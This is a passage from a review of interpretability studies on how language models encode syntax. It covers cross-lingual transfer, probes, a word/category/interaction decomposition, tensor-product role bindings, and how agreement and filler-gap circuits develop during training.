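The same method can show whether sharing depends on resemblance. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) trained directions on one language and tested them on others. They studied subject-verb number agreement, the choice between "he" and "she" after a name, and filler-gap dependencies. They used four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters and 15 languages, though not every language has all three patterns.

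Directions transferred between languages significantly better than to unrelated patterns or to sentences with arbitrary continuations. When the researchers substituted new grammatical continuations, the difference from the arbitrary ones remained significant for number agreement but mostly not for filler-gap dependencies.

Transfer was greater between languages with more similar syntax, for every pattern and at every position. Membership in the same language family predicted transfer less reliably. Like Kryvosheieva and colleagues' comparison of 90 languages, this result fits the usage-based account but is hard to interpret, because syntactic similarity also correlated with shared vocabulary and shared tokens. Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain all of the transfer, since directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

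This study also tested whether the frequency pattern from English constructions holds between languages. For mGPT, whose training data are public, the researchers compared the amount of training text in each language with the amount of transfer from and to that language.

| Correlation in mGPT | Number agreement | Gender agreement | Filler-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text and transfer sent | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
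| Amount of text and transfer received | 0.25 | 0.77 | −0.06 |
| Transfer sent and transfer received | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

None of the values in the second row is clearly negative, as they should be if rare languages depended on transfer from common ones. For gender agreement, the languages with more text even received more transfer. Languages that transferred a lot to others also tended to receive a lot, and these were mostly the languages with syntax closest to the rest. With only 7 to 13 languages per pattern, the correlations are as uncertain as those for English constructions. A language is a much larger unit than a construction, so frequency could matter within English even if it does not determine transfer between languages. Still, transfer in both studies is predicted by resemblance and not by frequency.

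### What graded sharing means for each account

The filler-gap results are good evidence against the version of the usage-based account in which the model stores each construction separately. In Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads contribute to relative clauses, which are common, and to topicalization, which is rare. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) extends the DAS method to models trained on roughly as much language as a child hears, but the Pythia result already shows that constructions can share quite specific components. Usage-based linguists can accommodate this because they allow for very abstract constructions. They would then have to say that the abstract pattern has its own component, which is close to what the modular account claims.

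The modular account has more difficulty explaining differences in strength. If one rule handles every filler, the result should not depend on whether the filler is a person or a thing, or on how closely two joined actions are related. But as with agreement and rare words, the shared heads may always do the same thing and receive a weaker signal for some words. The patching results are compatible with this explanation but do not confirm it, because Kumon and Yanaka averaged each head's effect over many words.

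One test would be to give the heads an equally strong filler signal for different words and measure their output. If the output still varied with the word, the heads themselves would be word-sensitive. If it did not, the variation would come from the representations that the heads read, which may mix general information about a filler with information about the particular word.

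## Separating word, category and combination inside a representation

Shared attention heads may receive a weaker signal for some words, depending on what the residual stream contains. The stream might mark every noun the same way, or it might mark "walk" and "cut" differently.

### What a probe can show

Researchers often begin with a probe, the kind of small classifier that Wei and colleagues trained on BERT's verb forms. To look for nouns and verbs, they collect activations for many words in context, label each one, and train the probe on some of them. A linear probe computes

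P(noun | **h**) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(**w**·**h** + *b*))),

where **h** is the activation, and training sets the direction **w** and the number *b*. If the probe does well on activations it has not seen, **h** contains something that separates nouns from verbs.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical probe that identifies grammatical categories with 85% accuracy. The probe could be recognising individual words rather than categories, because many words occur almost exclusively in one category. If it can tell that an activation belongs to "table", it can answer "noun" without any information about nouns in general.

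*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one way to check whether a grammar probe has only memorised words, called a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label and trains a second probe on those labels. Because the labels are random, the second probe can succeed only by memorising words. The grammar probe is informative to the extent that it outperforms the second probe.

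Shen and colleagues reverse the direction of probing by predicting a model's activations from two sets of features, one lexical (a standard vector for each word) and one syntactic (such as the word's part of speech and its depth in the sentence's syntax tree). They then leave out one set and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. Both sets contributed independently, so syntactic information is more than a by-product of word identity. But their regression only adds the two contributions and has no term for effects specific to one word in one category.

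A probe also can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of the number of a noun that is not the subject. In "the keys to the cabinet", a probe may well find "singular" at "cabinet", but the verb's form should not depend on it. Elazar and colleagues addressed this problem by removing the direction a probe had found and measuring the change in the model's performance.

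A probe can accurately read information from a model's activations even when that information has little effect on the model's answers. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on six Pythia models at eight points in their training. The probes were almost perfect from the earliest point, yet pushing the activation along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point. The tasks were not grammatical, and Xun tried only one simple kind of push at one place in the model, so the figure does not carry over to grammar. The result is still a good reason to follow a successful probe with tests of whether the model uses what the probe found.

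### The decomposition

Houghton and colleagues, whose mixed result in six models came up earlier, measure the missing term directly. They take words that occur in two categories, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. For each word in each category, they average the model's activations over many sentences. They then write the mean state of word *i* in category *c* as

M[*i*, *c*] = μ + α(*i*) + β(*c*) + γ(*i*, *c*).

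Here μ is the mean of all the states. The word effect α(*i*) is the average state for word *i* across its categories, minus μ. The category effect β(*c*) is the average state for category *c* across its words, minus μ. The interaction γ(*i*, *c*) is the remainder, which represents, for example, what the model encodes about "walk" as a noun beyond what it encodes about "walk" in general and nouns in general.

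Suppose the activations had only three numbers and the averages were these:

| | Noun | Verb | Mean of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (8, 3, 3) | (6, 1, 1) | (7, 2, 2) |
| cut | (0, 3, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Mean of the category | (4, 3, 2) | (4, 1, 2) | μ = (4, 2, 2) |

The word effect of "walk" is (7, 2, 2) − (4, 2, 2) = (3, 0, 0), and the category effect of nouns is (4, 3, 2) − (4, 2, 2) = (0, 1, 0). If the model only added these effects to (4, 2, 2), "walk" as a noun would be (7, 3, 2). It is actually (8, 3, 3), so the interaction is (1, 0, 1).

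Houghton and colleagues compare the sizes of the three parts by their squared lengths. In each of the four cells, the squared length is 9 for the word effect, 1 for the category effect and 2 for the interaction. The word effect therefore makes up 75% of the total of 12, the category effect 8% and the interaction 17%.

They also measure overlap, the share of one part that lies in the directions another part occupies. The word and category effects in the example are at right angles, so their overlap is 0. The interaction (1, 0, 1) lies partly along the word direction. Its squared length is 2, and its projection onto the word and category directions, (1, 0, 0), has a squared length of 1, so the overlap is 0.5. Some overlap occurs by chance, so the researchers compare each value with the overlap for 200 random sets of directions.

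A later component that read only the second number in this example would get 3 for both nouns and 1 for both verbs. It could therefore apply a rule to nouns in general, even though the full states contain an interaction. If the interaction changed the second number, the component would get a stronger noun signal for one word than for the other.

Because the interaction is a remainder, it also includes random error in the averages. A typical word in the study has only 15 to 19 occurrences per category, and squaring makes errors in either direction add to the measured length. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences in half, estimate the interaction in each half, and use the dot product of the two estimates as its size.

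Suppose there is no interaction, but chance produces an estimate of (0.4, −0.2, 0) in one half and (0.1, 0.2, 0) in the other. The squared lengths are 0.20 and 0.05, so either half alone would suggest a small interaction. The dot product is 0.04 − 0.04 = 0. The errors rarely cancel exactly, but their dot product is zero on average because the halves are independent. A real interaction appears in both halves, so it still contributes to the average dot product.

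The researchers redraw the halves 200 times and count a part as present if its 95% interval excludes zero. They tested the method on artificial states. When the states had no interaction, it detected one about 5% of the time, as expected. When they had an interaction of 10%, the median estimate was 10.1%.

### An interaction without a source in the data

To find out where interactions come from, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages. Each language has 60 words, four categories and 400 contexts, and each word occurs 24 times in every category. The probability of the next token depends on a weighted sum:

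score = *w*₁ × word + *w*₂ × category + *w*₃ × interaction + *w*₄ × context.

Setting *w*₃ to zero gives a language in which no combination of word and category is special. The networks had one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units. Half had a linear hidden layer, and half used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The experiment had 37,800 runs, with different weights, layer widths and random starting points.

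The ReLU networks still formed an interaction in 45% of runs on the languages that had none, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms. The linear networks cannot form an interaction at any width.

A single unit shows why. Suppose it receives 2 from "walk" and 0 from "cut", plus 1 from a noun and −1 from a verb. The sums are 3 for "walk" as a noun, 1 for "walk" as a verb, 1 for "cut" as a noun and −1 for "cut" as a verb. A linear unit outputs these sums unchanged, and the decomposition gives an interaction of zero. A ReLU unit changes the −1 to 0. The mean is then 1.25, and the word effect of "walk" and the category effect of nouns are both 0.75. "Walk" as a noun therefore has an interaction of 3 − 1.25 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.25, even though the unit's input was additive.

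Some of the structure specific to a word in a category therefore comes from the architecture, so finding it in a language model does not prove that the training data contained anything unusual about that word, although that is the usual inference.

Houghton and colleagues relate the result to the usage-based view that speakers store even regular forms. The resemblance is limited, because every combination in these languages occurred equally often, so the experiment can't show whether repetition strengthens an interaction. The effect was very small, with a median of 0.56% in the widest networks. A transformer applies a nonlinear step in every layer and might accumulate more, so researchers can't simply subtract the small networks' figure from a transformer's.

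### Nouns, verbs, subjects and objects in six transformers

Houghton and colleagues then applied the decomposition to three Pythia models and three models trained on BabyLM, a 100-million-word collection meant to resemble the language available to a child. The largest of the six models had 1.4 billion parameters. They took 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object, from about 41,000 grammatically annotated English sentences. Each word had to occur at least ten times in each category.

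The table shows how the stable part of a word's representation, with context averaged out, divides up at the last layer.

| | BabyLM models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| **Noun or verb** | | |
| Word | 81–85% | 66–69% |
| Category | 5–7% | 8–10% |
| Interaction | 10–12% | 23–24% |
| **Subject or object** | | |
| Word | 89–90% | 83–84% |
| Category | 4–5% | 7–8% |
| Interaction | 5–7% | 9% |

For nouns and verbs, the interaction is larger than the category effect in every model. The models encode more about how the noun and verb uses of a word such as "walk" differ than about how nouns and verbs differ in general. The interaction is below 1% in the first layer and grows as the model processes the context.

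These percentages exclude variation specific to the sentence, which makes up 56% to 72% of all variation in a word's state. The word accounts for 19% to 38% of the total, the category for 1% to 3%, and the interaction for 2% to 8%.

The interaction for nouns and verbs is about twice as large in the Pythia models, which were trained on roughly 100 times as much text as the BabyLM models. Training on more text may lead a model to store more about particular combinations, as a usage-based linguist would expect. But the two families were also trained on different kinds of text, and the BabyLM models went through theirs 20 times, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of text.

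Nouns and verbs also appear in different contexts, such as "the walk" and "to walk", so an interaction could reflect the preceding word. To test this, Houghton and colleagues used a linear formula, fitted on other words, to predict each word's state from the state just before it. The preceding context accounted for only 8% to 21% of the interaction at the last layer. Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network made almost no difference.

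Differences in meaning are harder to rule out. The noun "bear" and the verb "bear" have unrelated meanings, so even a strictly modular grammar would list them separately in its lexicon. An interaction between word and part of speech may therefore reflect two stored meanings and be weak evidence about how a model applies a grammatical rule. Comparing subjects with objects is a better test, because the noun "bear" means the same in both positions. The interaction is smaller in that comparison but still present.

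Removing the category direction leaves more than 99% of the word effect intact, so a later component that applies a general rule could read the category with almost no interference from the word's identity. The overlap between the category and word effects is 4 to 13 times the chance level, but it is tiny in absolute terms.

The interaction is less cleanly separated from the word and category effects. Between 11% and 24% of it lies in the directions of those effects for nouns and verbs, and between 7% and 18% for subjects and objects, when chance would give at most about 6%. Part of what is specific to a combination therefore lies in directions that carry general information. If that part changes the signal along the category direction, a general rule that relies on this direction could work better for some combinations than for others. Houghton and colleagues did not report how much of the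 overlap involves the category direction rather than the word directions.

They also trained probes to identify a word's category after removing the direction that all words share. Each probe dealt with a single word, so it could not succeed by recognising the word.

| Largest model of each family | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM, 1.3 billion parameters | 90% | 80% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 94% | 84% |

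Accuracy with shuffled labels was 50% to 52%. The models evidently encode a word's category both in a form common to all words and in a form specific to that word. However, these probes use individual occurrences, and different words tend to have different neighbours, so some of the accuracy may come from those typical neighbours.

Houghton and colleagues did not remove or replace either form, so it remains unknown which one the models rely on. They found that the interaction's share hardly changes in the final step that converts the last layer into scores for the next token. The interaction therefore reaches the model's output, but it may not affect agreement or any other grammatical choice. The study covers only English, two pairs of categories and fairly small models. It excludes words that are rare in either category, so it cannot show whether the interaction grows with frequency, as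 the usage-based account predicts.

### A shared direction for grammaticality

A model might encode something still more abstract than a category, namely whether a sentence is grammatical at all. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, searched for this in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe has almost nothing to learn. It takes the average state of the grammatical sentences, subtracts the average state of the ungrammatical ones, and uses the difference as its direction:

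θ = mean(grammatical) − mean(ungrammatical).

The probe classifies a new sentence with state **x** as grammatical if θ·**x** is above zero. The state comes from the last layer, usually at the final punctuation mark. Li and Kim first subtract the average state for that token, so that the probe can't separate the sentences by whether they end in a full stop or a question mark.

A single probe, fitted to examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, was tested on BLiMP's 67 phenomena. A test counted as successful if the probe beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least 5 percentage points. The probe succeeded on 13% of the phenomena in the smallest model and 94% in the largest Qwen3 model.

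In a second experiment, Li and Kim fitted each probe to a single phenomenon and tested it on others. For instance, a direction learned from agreement errors could help detect errors with polarity items. Leaving out every test within the same kind of phenomenon lowered the success rate at the end of the sentence by only about 2%. But accuracy was about 7% higher when the probe stayed within one kind of phenomenon, and 14% higher when they read the state at the word where the error appears. Just before that word, where the two sentences are still equally acceptable, the probes detected nothing.

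Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, so θ might only track probability. To separate grammaticality from probability, Li and Kim fitted probes to unusually probable ungrammatical sentences and unusually improbable grammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability should have given the wrong answers on ordinary sentences, but the largest drop in average accuracy for any model was 3.19 points.

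Implausible events also make sentences sound bad. Li and Kim computed a direction φ for such properties, including plausibility and truth, and removed it from the probe:

θ′ = θ − [(θ·φ) / (φ·φ)] φ.

The probes worked about as well as before. When φ was instead the average direction for other grammatical phenomena, the probes could no longer tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The phenomena therefore share a direction that differs from those for probability and general oddness.

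This is evidence of abstraction, but a grammaticality direction is different from a grammatical rule. A model could detect agreement errors and misplaced polarity items by separate means that each add to the same direction. That would reconcile the result with Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that many BLiMP phenomena share few of their most responsive units. A method that keeps only the top 1% of units would also miss a weak signal spread across thousands of them.

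The direction is weak in practice. In five of the strongest models, successful probes classified English sentences correctly 66.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It is also unclear what the direction does, because Li and Kim did not test how changing it affects predictions. They say that its connection to the model's representation of syntactic structure remains to be established. In the Llama models, probes fitted to English worked nearly as well on five other languages as probes fitted to those languages did, but in two other models most of this transfer was missing. Whether a model has a general direction may therefore depend on its size and the languages in its training text.

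### Words bound to roles

Neither a word effect nor a category effect says who did what. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words and the same categories. To tell them apart, a model must attach each word to its position. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models do so in a way that a single equation can describe:

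**E** = **W**(Σ*ᵢ* **f***ᵢ* ⊗ **r***ᵢ*) + **b**.

Each word has a vector **f***ᵢ*, its filler, and each position has a vector **r***ᵢ*, its role. The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. If "cats" is (2, 1) and "subject" is (1, 3), then "cats" as subject is a table with rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). The equation adds up these tables for the whole sentence, and **W** and **b** convert the sum into a vector of the size the model uses. The scheme treats all words alike, because "cats" has the same filler whether it is subject or object, and every subject has the same role.

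Even this scheme produces an interaction in Houghton and colleagues' sense. Suppose fillers and roles were single numbers, with "walk" = 3, "cut" = 1, noun = 2 and verb = 1. The products are 6 for "walk" as a noun and 3 as a verb, and 2 and 1 for "cut", with a mean of 3. The word effect of "walk" is 1.5 and the category effect of nouns is 1, which leaves an interaction of 6 − 3 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for "walk" as a noun. The combination is still regular, because anyone who knew the two numbers and the rule "multiply" could predict it.

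An interaction is therefore fully item-specific only if the word and the category do not predict it. Houghton and colleagues did not test this, so the interaction they found could be a mixture of stored detail and systematic multiplication.

McCoy and colleagues tested it with a method they call DISCOVER. They choose a set of roles, then train the equation's vectors to match a model's activations as closely as possible. They then replace the activations with the equation's output and run the model from there. If the model still gives the right answer, the equation has captured the information required to produce it.

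Their main test used GPT-OSS, a model with about 20 billion parameters, on six tasks. Three were grammatical: turning active sentences into passives, past tense into present, and statements into questions. Changing past tense to present requires agreement, because English verbs mostly show number only in the present. The researchers replaced the activations in every layer for every input token that varied between examples. With roles such as "adjective modifying the object", accuracy stayed within about 2.4 points of the unaltered model's on all six tasks. Accuracy was lower with roles based on counting words from either end.

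Word order mattered more in another of their experiments, on the activation at the full stop in seven language models. For sentences of varied structure, roles based on counting words were much better than syntactic ones. The activation apparently contains something closer to a list of words than a syntax tree. The test used a separately trained decoder to read the activation, so it shows what the activation contains, not how the models use it.

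McCoy and colleagues also edited single words and roles in GPT-OSS. To move "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the equation's vector for "polite" as object adjective and added its vector for "polite" as subject adjective. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to change the tense, this worked 98% of the time for adjectives and 96% of the time for relative clauses, where the verb inside the clause sometimes had to change number to agree with its new noun. Across 31 kinds of edit in all six tasks, the average success rate was 90.3%. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed.

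These results show more than a probe could because the edits change the model's output. Editing the activations at a word was almost enough to replace it with another. Moving a word to a new role also required edits at other words, and accuracy dropped substantially without them. Information about structure is general in GPT-OSS, but it is spread over the sentence. The method does not identify which heads or MLP blocks produce this information, so it cannot show whether they form a separable component.

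McCoy and colleagues tested whether each pairing of word and role has its own arbitrary code by withholding some pairings when they trained the equation. If "scientist" never appeared as a subject, the equation had to construct that pairing from "scientist" in other roles and from other subjects. On every task except arithmetic, it did much better than it could have if the codes were arbitrary, so storing each pairing separately cannot by itself explain the results on those tasks.

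But only the equation lacked those pairings. GPT-OSS's training data presumably included "scientist" as a subject many times, and McCoy and colleagues point out that a network might develop systematic codes only for combinations it has encountered. They cite experiments by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues also chose words that GPT-OSS processes as single tokens, which favours common words. The systematic codes could therefore depend on broad experience with each word, even though they look like a rule in the network's internal representations.

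McCoy and colleagues call the networks approximately symbolic. The decoder reconstructed 96% of the varied sentences from the equation's version of GPT-OSS's middle-layer activation at the full stop, compared with 71% from the real activation. They infer that the real activation follows the equation with some deviations, and that the equation's version is cleaner. The deviations may be noise, or they may hold the word-specific detail that usage-based linguists expect. If they are larger for words that rarely occur in a given role, frequency has affected the representation. If they are equally large for all words, little is lost by leaving them out of the symbolic description.

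## Following grammatical components through training

The three attention heads that serve all seven filler-gap constructions in Pythia 1B could have done so from the start, or each construction could have had its own mechanism until the mechanisms merged. Researchers can't distinguish these histories by testing only the finished model, but they can by running the same test on checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers save during training.

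The second history resembles Tomasello's description of children, whose general patterns develop from phrases tied to particular words. The first fits the modular account better, although a learned module could also form gradually.

Checkpoints show when a component changes, but not which property of the training data changed it. Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, a model trains on more questions, but it also trains on more of everything else and updates its weights 2,000 times. If it learns a common construction before a rare one, the obvious explanation is frequency, but the common construction may also be simpler, or the word that follows it may be easier to predict.

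### How early grammar appears

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) points out that most early research on how language models work internally looked only at the final model. The paper instead studies how attention heads that focus on a word's syntactic neighbours develop during training. Models like BERT acquire these heads through ordinary training, without anyone building them in.

*Attention Head Specialization* (2026) studies small BERT models trained for 15,000 steps on 5,000, 20,000 or 60,000 sequences of text. With larger datasets, attention heads specialized for grammatical relations could emerge abruptly. Since the number of steps was the same, longer training alone does not explain the difference. The most common grammatical relations all needed about the same amount of text, which suggests that the models acquire them together. This looks more like a general mechanism emerging than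 separate patterns building up slowly. But the comparison left out rare relations, where an effect of frequency would be easiest to see.

Syntactic abilities generally appear early in training. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) places them in roughly the first 20% for models like BERT. Before that, a model's predictions resemble word frequencies at first, and then word-pair frequencies. Models learn similar grammatical generalisations regardless of their random starting weights and the order of their training text.

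Internal signs of grammar also appear early. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) tracks the neurons in Pythia models whose activity departs furthest from a bell curve. These neurons stand out within the first 25,000 of 143,000 training steps and become more distinctive as the models' grammatical accuracy improves. Many things change at once early in training, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that the neurons cause the improvement.

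In Pythia 6.9B, the part of the activations that reflects syntax peaks much earlier than the part that reflects meaning, according to *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026). The syntactic part was already large at step 512, though it was spread across the layers differently than at the end of training. Smaller Pythia models still fail at subject-verb agreement at that step, so a model may encode syntactic information before it can use it.

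### An agreement circuit that keeps changing

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed history of a grammatical component. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B and in ten versions of Pythia 410M with different random seeds. To pass a pair such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", a model had to prefer "is" after the first and "are" after the second.

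Up to step 512, every model preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, so each passed fewer than 2% of the pairs. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the smaller models was 96.9%, and Pythia 1B reached 99.0%. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen slightly, to 91.7% and 94.8% respectively.

To find out whether the components had settled too, Yao and colleagues measured the agreement gap *G*, the logarithm of the correct verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. They then calculated two scores for any set of components:

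necessity = (*G* − *G*_average) / *G*

sufficiency = (*G* − *G*_swap) / (*G* − *G*_source)

*G*_average is the gap after replacing the components' activations with average values. *G*_swap is the gap after replacing them with the activations from the other sentence of the pair, and *G*_source is the gap when the model processes that other sentence in full.

For example, Yao and colleagues picked out 18 neurons and one attention head in the final version of Pythia 1B. *G* was 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on the others. Replacing this circuit's activations with averages lowered *G* by 2.72, to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is 2.72 / 3.48, or 78%. Swapping the activations lowered *G* by 5.77, to −2.29, so its sufficiency is 5.77 / 6.96, or 83%.

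At each checkpoint, they also estimated how many neurons at the subject's position it took to reach 50% on both scores. The number generally fell after the models had learned agreement, then levelled off about halfway through training. In Pythia 1B, it fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. Of the 21 important neurons at step 18,000, 18 were also in the final set. In two of the smaller models, the number rose sharply late in training, just when their prediction errors jumped.

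The attention heads changed more. In Pythia 1B, two heads in the last layer at first carried the subject's number to the verb, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Many of the neurons that had worked with the early head came to work with the later one. None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

A grammatical component can therefore change location while the model's answers stay almost the same. If "fixed" means that the same parts handle agreement throughout training, these circuits were not fixed. By the end, they were more modular in another respect, because a small circuit handled most of the agreement in different constructions. Yao and colleagues had found the Pythia 1B circuit using sentences with a prepositional phrase, but it worked about as well when a relative clause separated the subject from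 the verb. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. It also worked with new nouns and verbs, but it failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The circuit's final stage may depend on the kind of word before the verb.

Yao and colleagues compare this history to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later replaces that solution with a more compact and general one. The comparison is plausible, but they tested the small circuit's generality only at the end of training, so the larger early circuit may have been just as general. They suggest that the early circuit forms from features that happen to help and then serves as a scaffold for the smaller one, but they have not tested this explanation.

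The results also do not settle the effect of word frequency. All the nouns in the constructed sentences are single-token words for people, such as "doctor" and "teacher", so the experiment does not compare familiar words with truly rare ones.

### Two filler-gap constructions in a small model

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Atrey Desai and Sathvik Nair followed two constructions that differ greatly in frequency. Main-clause questions such as "What did the student read?" are common in speech to children, while topicalization, as in "Actually, the book the author read", hardly occurs there. They examined a BabyLM model with the same design as GPT-2 small at 19 checkpoints, from 1 million to 100 million tokens of training.

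At each checkpoint, they trained DAS directions on one construction and tested them on both. They ran every experiment with at least six random seeds and reported the largest log-odds effect across the 12 layers. The largest of 12 values tends to be positive even if no layer carries useful information, so a small effect is weak evidence that any layer does.

The effect for questions rose from about 0.8 after 1 million tokens to 10.6 after 100 million. The table shows all four combinations at 100 million tokens.

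| Direction trained on | Direction tested on | Log-odds effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalization | Topicalization | 9.79 |
| Topicalization | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalization | 6.21 |

Averaged over the 19 checkpoints, effects within a construction were 1.33 larger than effects across constructions. That average includes early checkpoints, when all the effects were small, and the final difference, at 100 million tokens, was about 3.2. Effects were also 0.67 larger on average when the missing objects in the training and test sentences matched in animacy, as Boguraev and colleagues had found in larger models.

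All four effects rose during training, which suggests that the model developed something shared between the two constructions alongside something specific to each. If it had first built two separate mechanisms and merged them later, transfer between them should have stayed near zero while the effects within each construction grew. The specific part persisted with more training, since transfer levelled off after 100 million tokens and stayed below the effects within a construction.

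Some of that specific part may come from DAS. Kumon and Yanaka observed that DAS can fit a direction too closely to its training examples, and such a direction would work best on the construction it was trained on. Testing each checkpoint with a method that needs no training, such as activation patching, would show how much of the gap remains.

The growth of the effects is also hard to interpret because the log-odds effect depends partly on the model's preferences. A model that barely prefers a full stop to "him" will show a small effect even if its mechanism for fillers is already general. The size of transfer relative to the effect within the receiving construction would better indicate how much the two constructions share.

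This matters for Desai and Nair's conclusion that children need biases specific to language as well as general statistical learning. They point out that children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months, whereas the model's effect was only about 3 after 10 million tokens, which corresponds to the language a child has heard by ages two to five. The effect exceeded 8 only after about 50 million tokens. But some of this delay may reflect poor prediction in general rather than the lack of a shared mechanism.

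### Why the rare construction transferred better

Desai and Nair found that transfer from topicalization to questions was stronger than transfer from questions to topicalization, by 0.57 on average and by 1.61 at 100 million tokens. They had predicted that transfer would run mainly from questions to topicalization, in line with Boguraev and colleagues' proposal that rare constructions reuse mechanisms developed for common ones.

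Differences in scale explain only a little of this asymmetry. Questions allow slightly larger effects than topicalization, so any direction might score higher on them. But when each transfer effect is divided by the effect of a direction trained on the receiving construction, transfer from topicalization to questions is still higher, at 74% (7.82 / 10.56), than transfer from questions to topicalization, at 63% (6.21 / 9.79).

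Desai and Nair suggest that the model sees so many questions that it develops a representation specific to them, which transfers poorly. In their account, it sees too little topicalization to develop a specific representation for it, so it uses a more general mechanism. A usage-based linguist could accept this explanation, since repetition would still strengthen what the model knows about a particular construction. But the explanation reverses the usual expectation that frequent patterns supply the general mechanism.

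If the explanation is right, topicalization should lose its advantage once the model has learned a representation specific to it. Desai and Nair examined nine later checkpoints, up to 1 billion tokens, and reported in their text that the two directions of transfer became similar, but the caption of the figure plotting this comparison describes the asymmetry as persisting and slightly increasing. Until this contradiction is resolved, the later checkpoints are poor evidence for or against the explanation. They also come from repeated passes over the same 100 million words, so the additional training added no new examples of topicalization.

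Another possible explanation is the variety of the test sentences. The templates can produce about 21,000 different pairs for questions and 1,875,000 for topicalization, because each topicalized sentence has its own fronted noun phrase and opening adverb, while every question starts with "who" or "what". Desai and Nair drew 2,000 training examples from each pool. A direction trained on the more varied topicalized sentences may rely less on particular words and so transfer better, even if the model treats the two constructions alike.

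Topicalization also differs from questions in ways unrelated to frequency, such as having a full phrase as its filler. Comparing only two constructions cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of any other difference between them.

### Common constructions mature first

Kumon and Yanaka also compared a common construction with a rare one, but used activation patching on Pythia 1B at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 143,000. The common construction was the embedded question ("The man knows who the teacher liked"), and the rare one was the pseudocleft ("Who the dancer is listening to is"). Kumon and Yanaka describe embedded questions as about 15 times as frequent. Boguraev and colleagues' counts of 308 and 6 give a ratio of about 50, but a count of six is too small for a precise figure.

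The effects of patching grew throughout training for both constructions, and faster in the early layers than in the later ones. Effects in the residual stream were close to their final size by step 4,000 (about 3% of training) for embedded questions, but were still below it at step 10,000 (about 7%) for pseudoclefts. The next checkpoint is the last one, so the effects for pseudoclefts could have reached their final size at any point between the two.

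The model came to use the same mechanism for both constructions, and the other filler-gap constructions followed a similar pattern. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that common constructions mature sooner and rare ones more gradually. If frequency is the cause, it affected how soon the model used the shared mechanism for each construction more than which mechanism it used. Studying only the final model would not have revealed this influence.

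The delay may come from later parts of the model rather than the shared heads. For both constructions, effects in the attention heads approached their final size sooner than effects in the residual stream, so the heads might have been passing on information about the filler while those later parts were still learning what to predict from it. The sentence can end after an embedded question, but after the opening clause of a pseudocleft the model has to predict "is".

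Jian and Manning also found that GPT-2 small learned types of verbs in a regular order. Its predictions after reciprocal verbs, which describe what people do to each other, began to diverge at a median of 950 steps, compared with 1,900 for verbs like "give". The order was the same in three training runs, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. It could still come from the frequency of the verbs, the variety of words that follow them, or how easily a transformer learns each pattern.

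In Pythia 1B, the heads for filler-gap dependencies are in layers 7 and 9, while the main head for agreement at the end of training is in layer 13. The two rules therefore rely mainly on different heads, as the modular account would predict. The separation is incomplete, though, because Kumon and Yanaka improved agreement across an intervening phrase by amplifying the filler-gap heads. Kumon and Yanaka's checkpoints also skip the period in which Yao and colleagues saw the agreement heads change places, so a similar change in the filler-gap heads could have gone unnoticed.

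"Early" refers to different amounts of training in these studies. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so by step 1,000, Kumon and Yanaka's first checkpoint, it has processed about 20 times as much text as the whole BabyLM collection contains. By step 2,000, when Yao and colleagues found that the models had mastered agreement, it has processed about 40 times as much. Desai and Nair's checkpoints cover a stage that the Pythia studies largely miss, though the two kinds of model also differ in size, training text and how often their weights are updated.

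### Frequency in the word vectors

A transformer looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table before running its first layer. The table has one row per token, and the model learns these rows during training. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) examines this table at 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, another model with public checkpoints.

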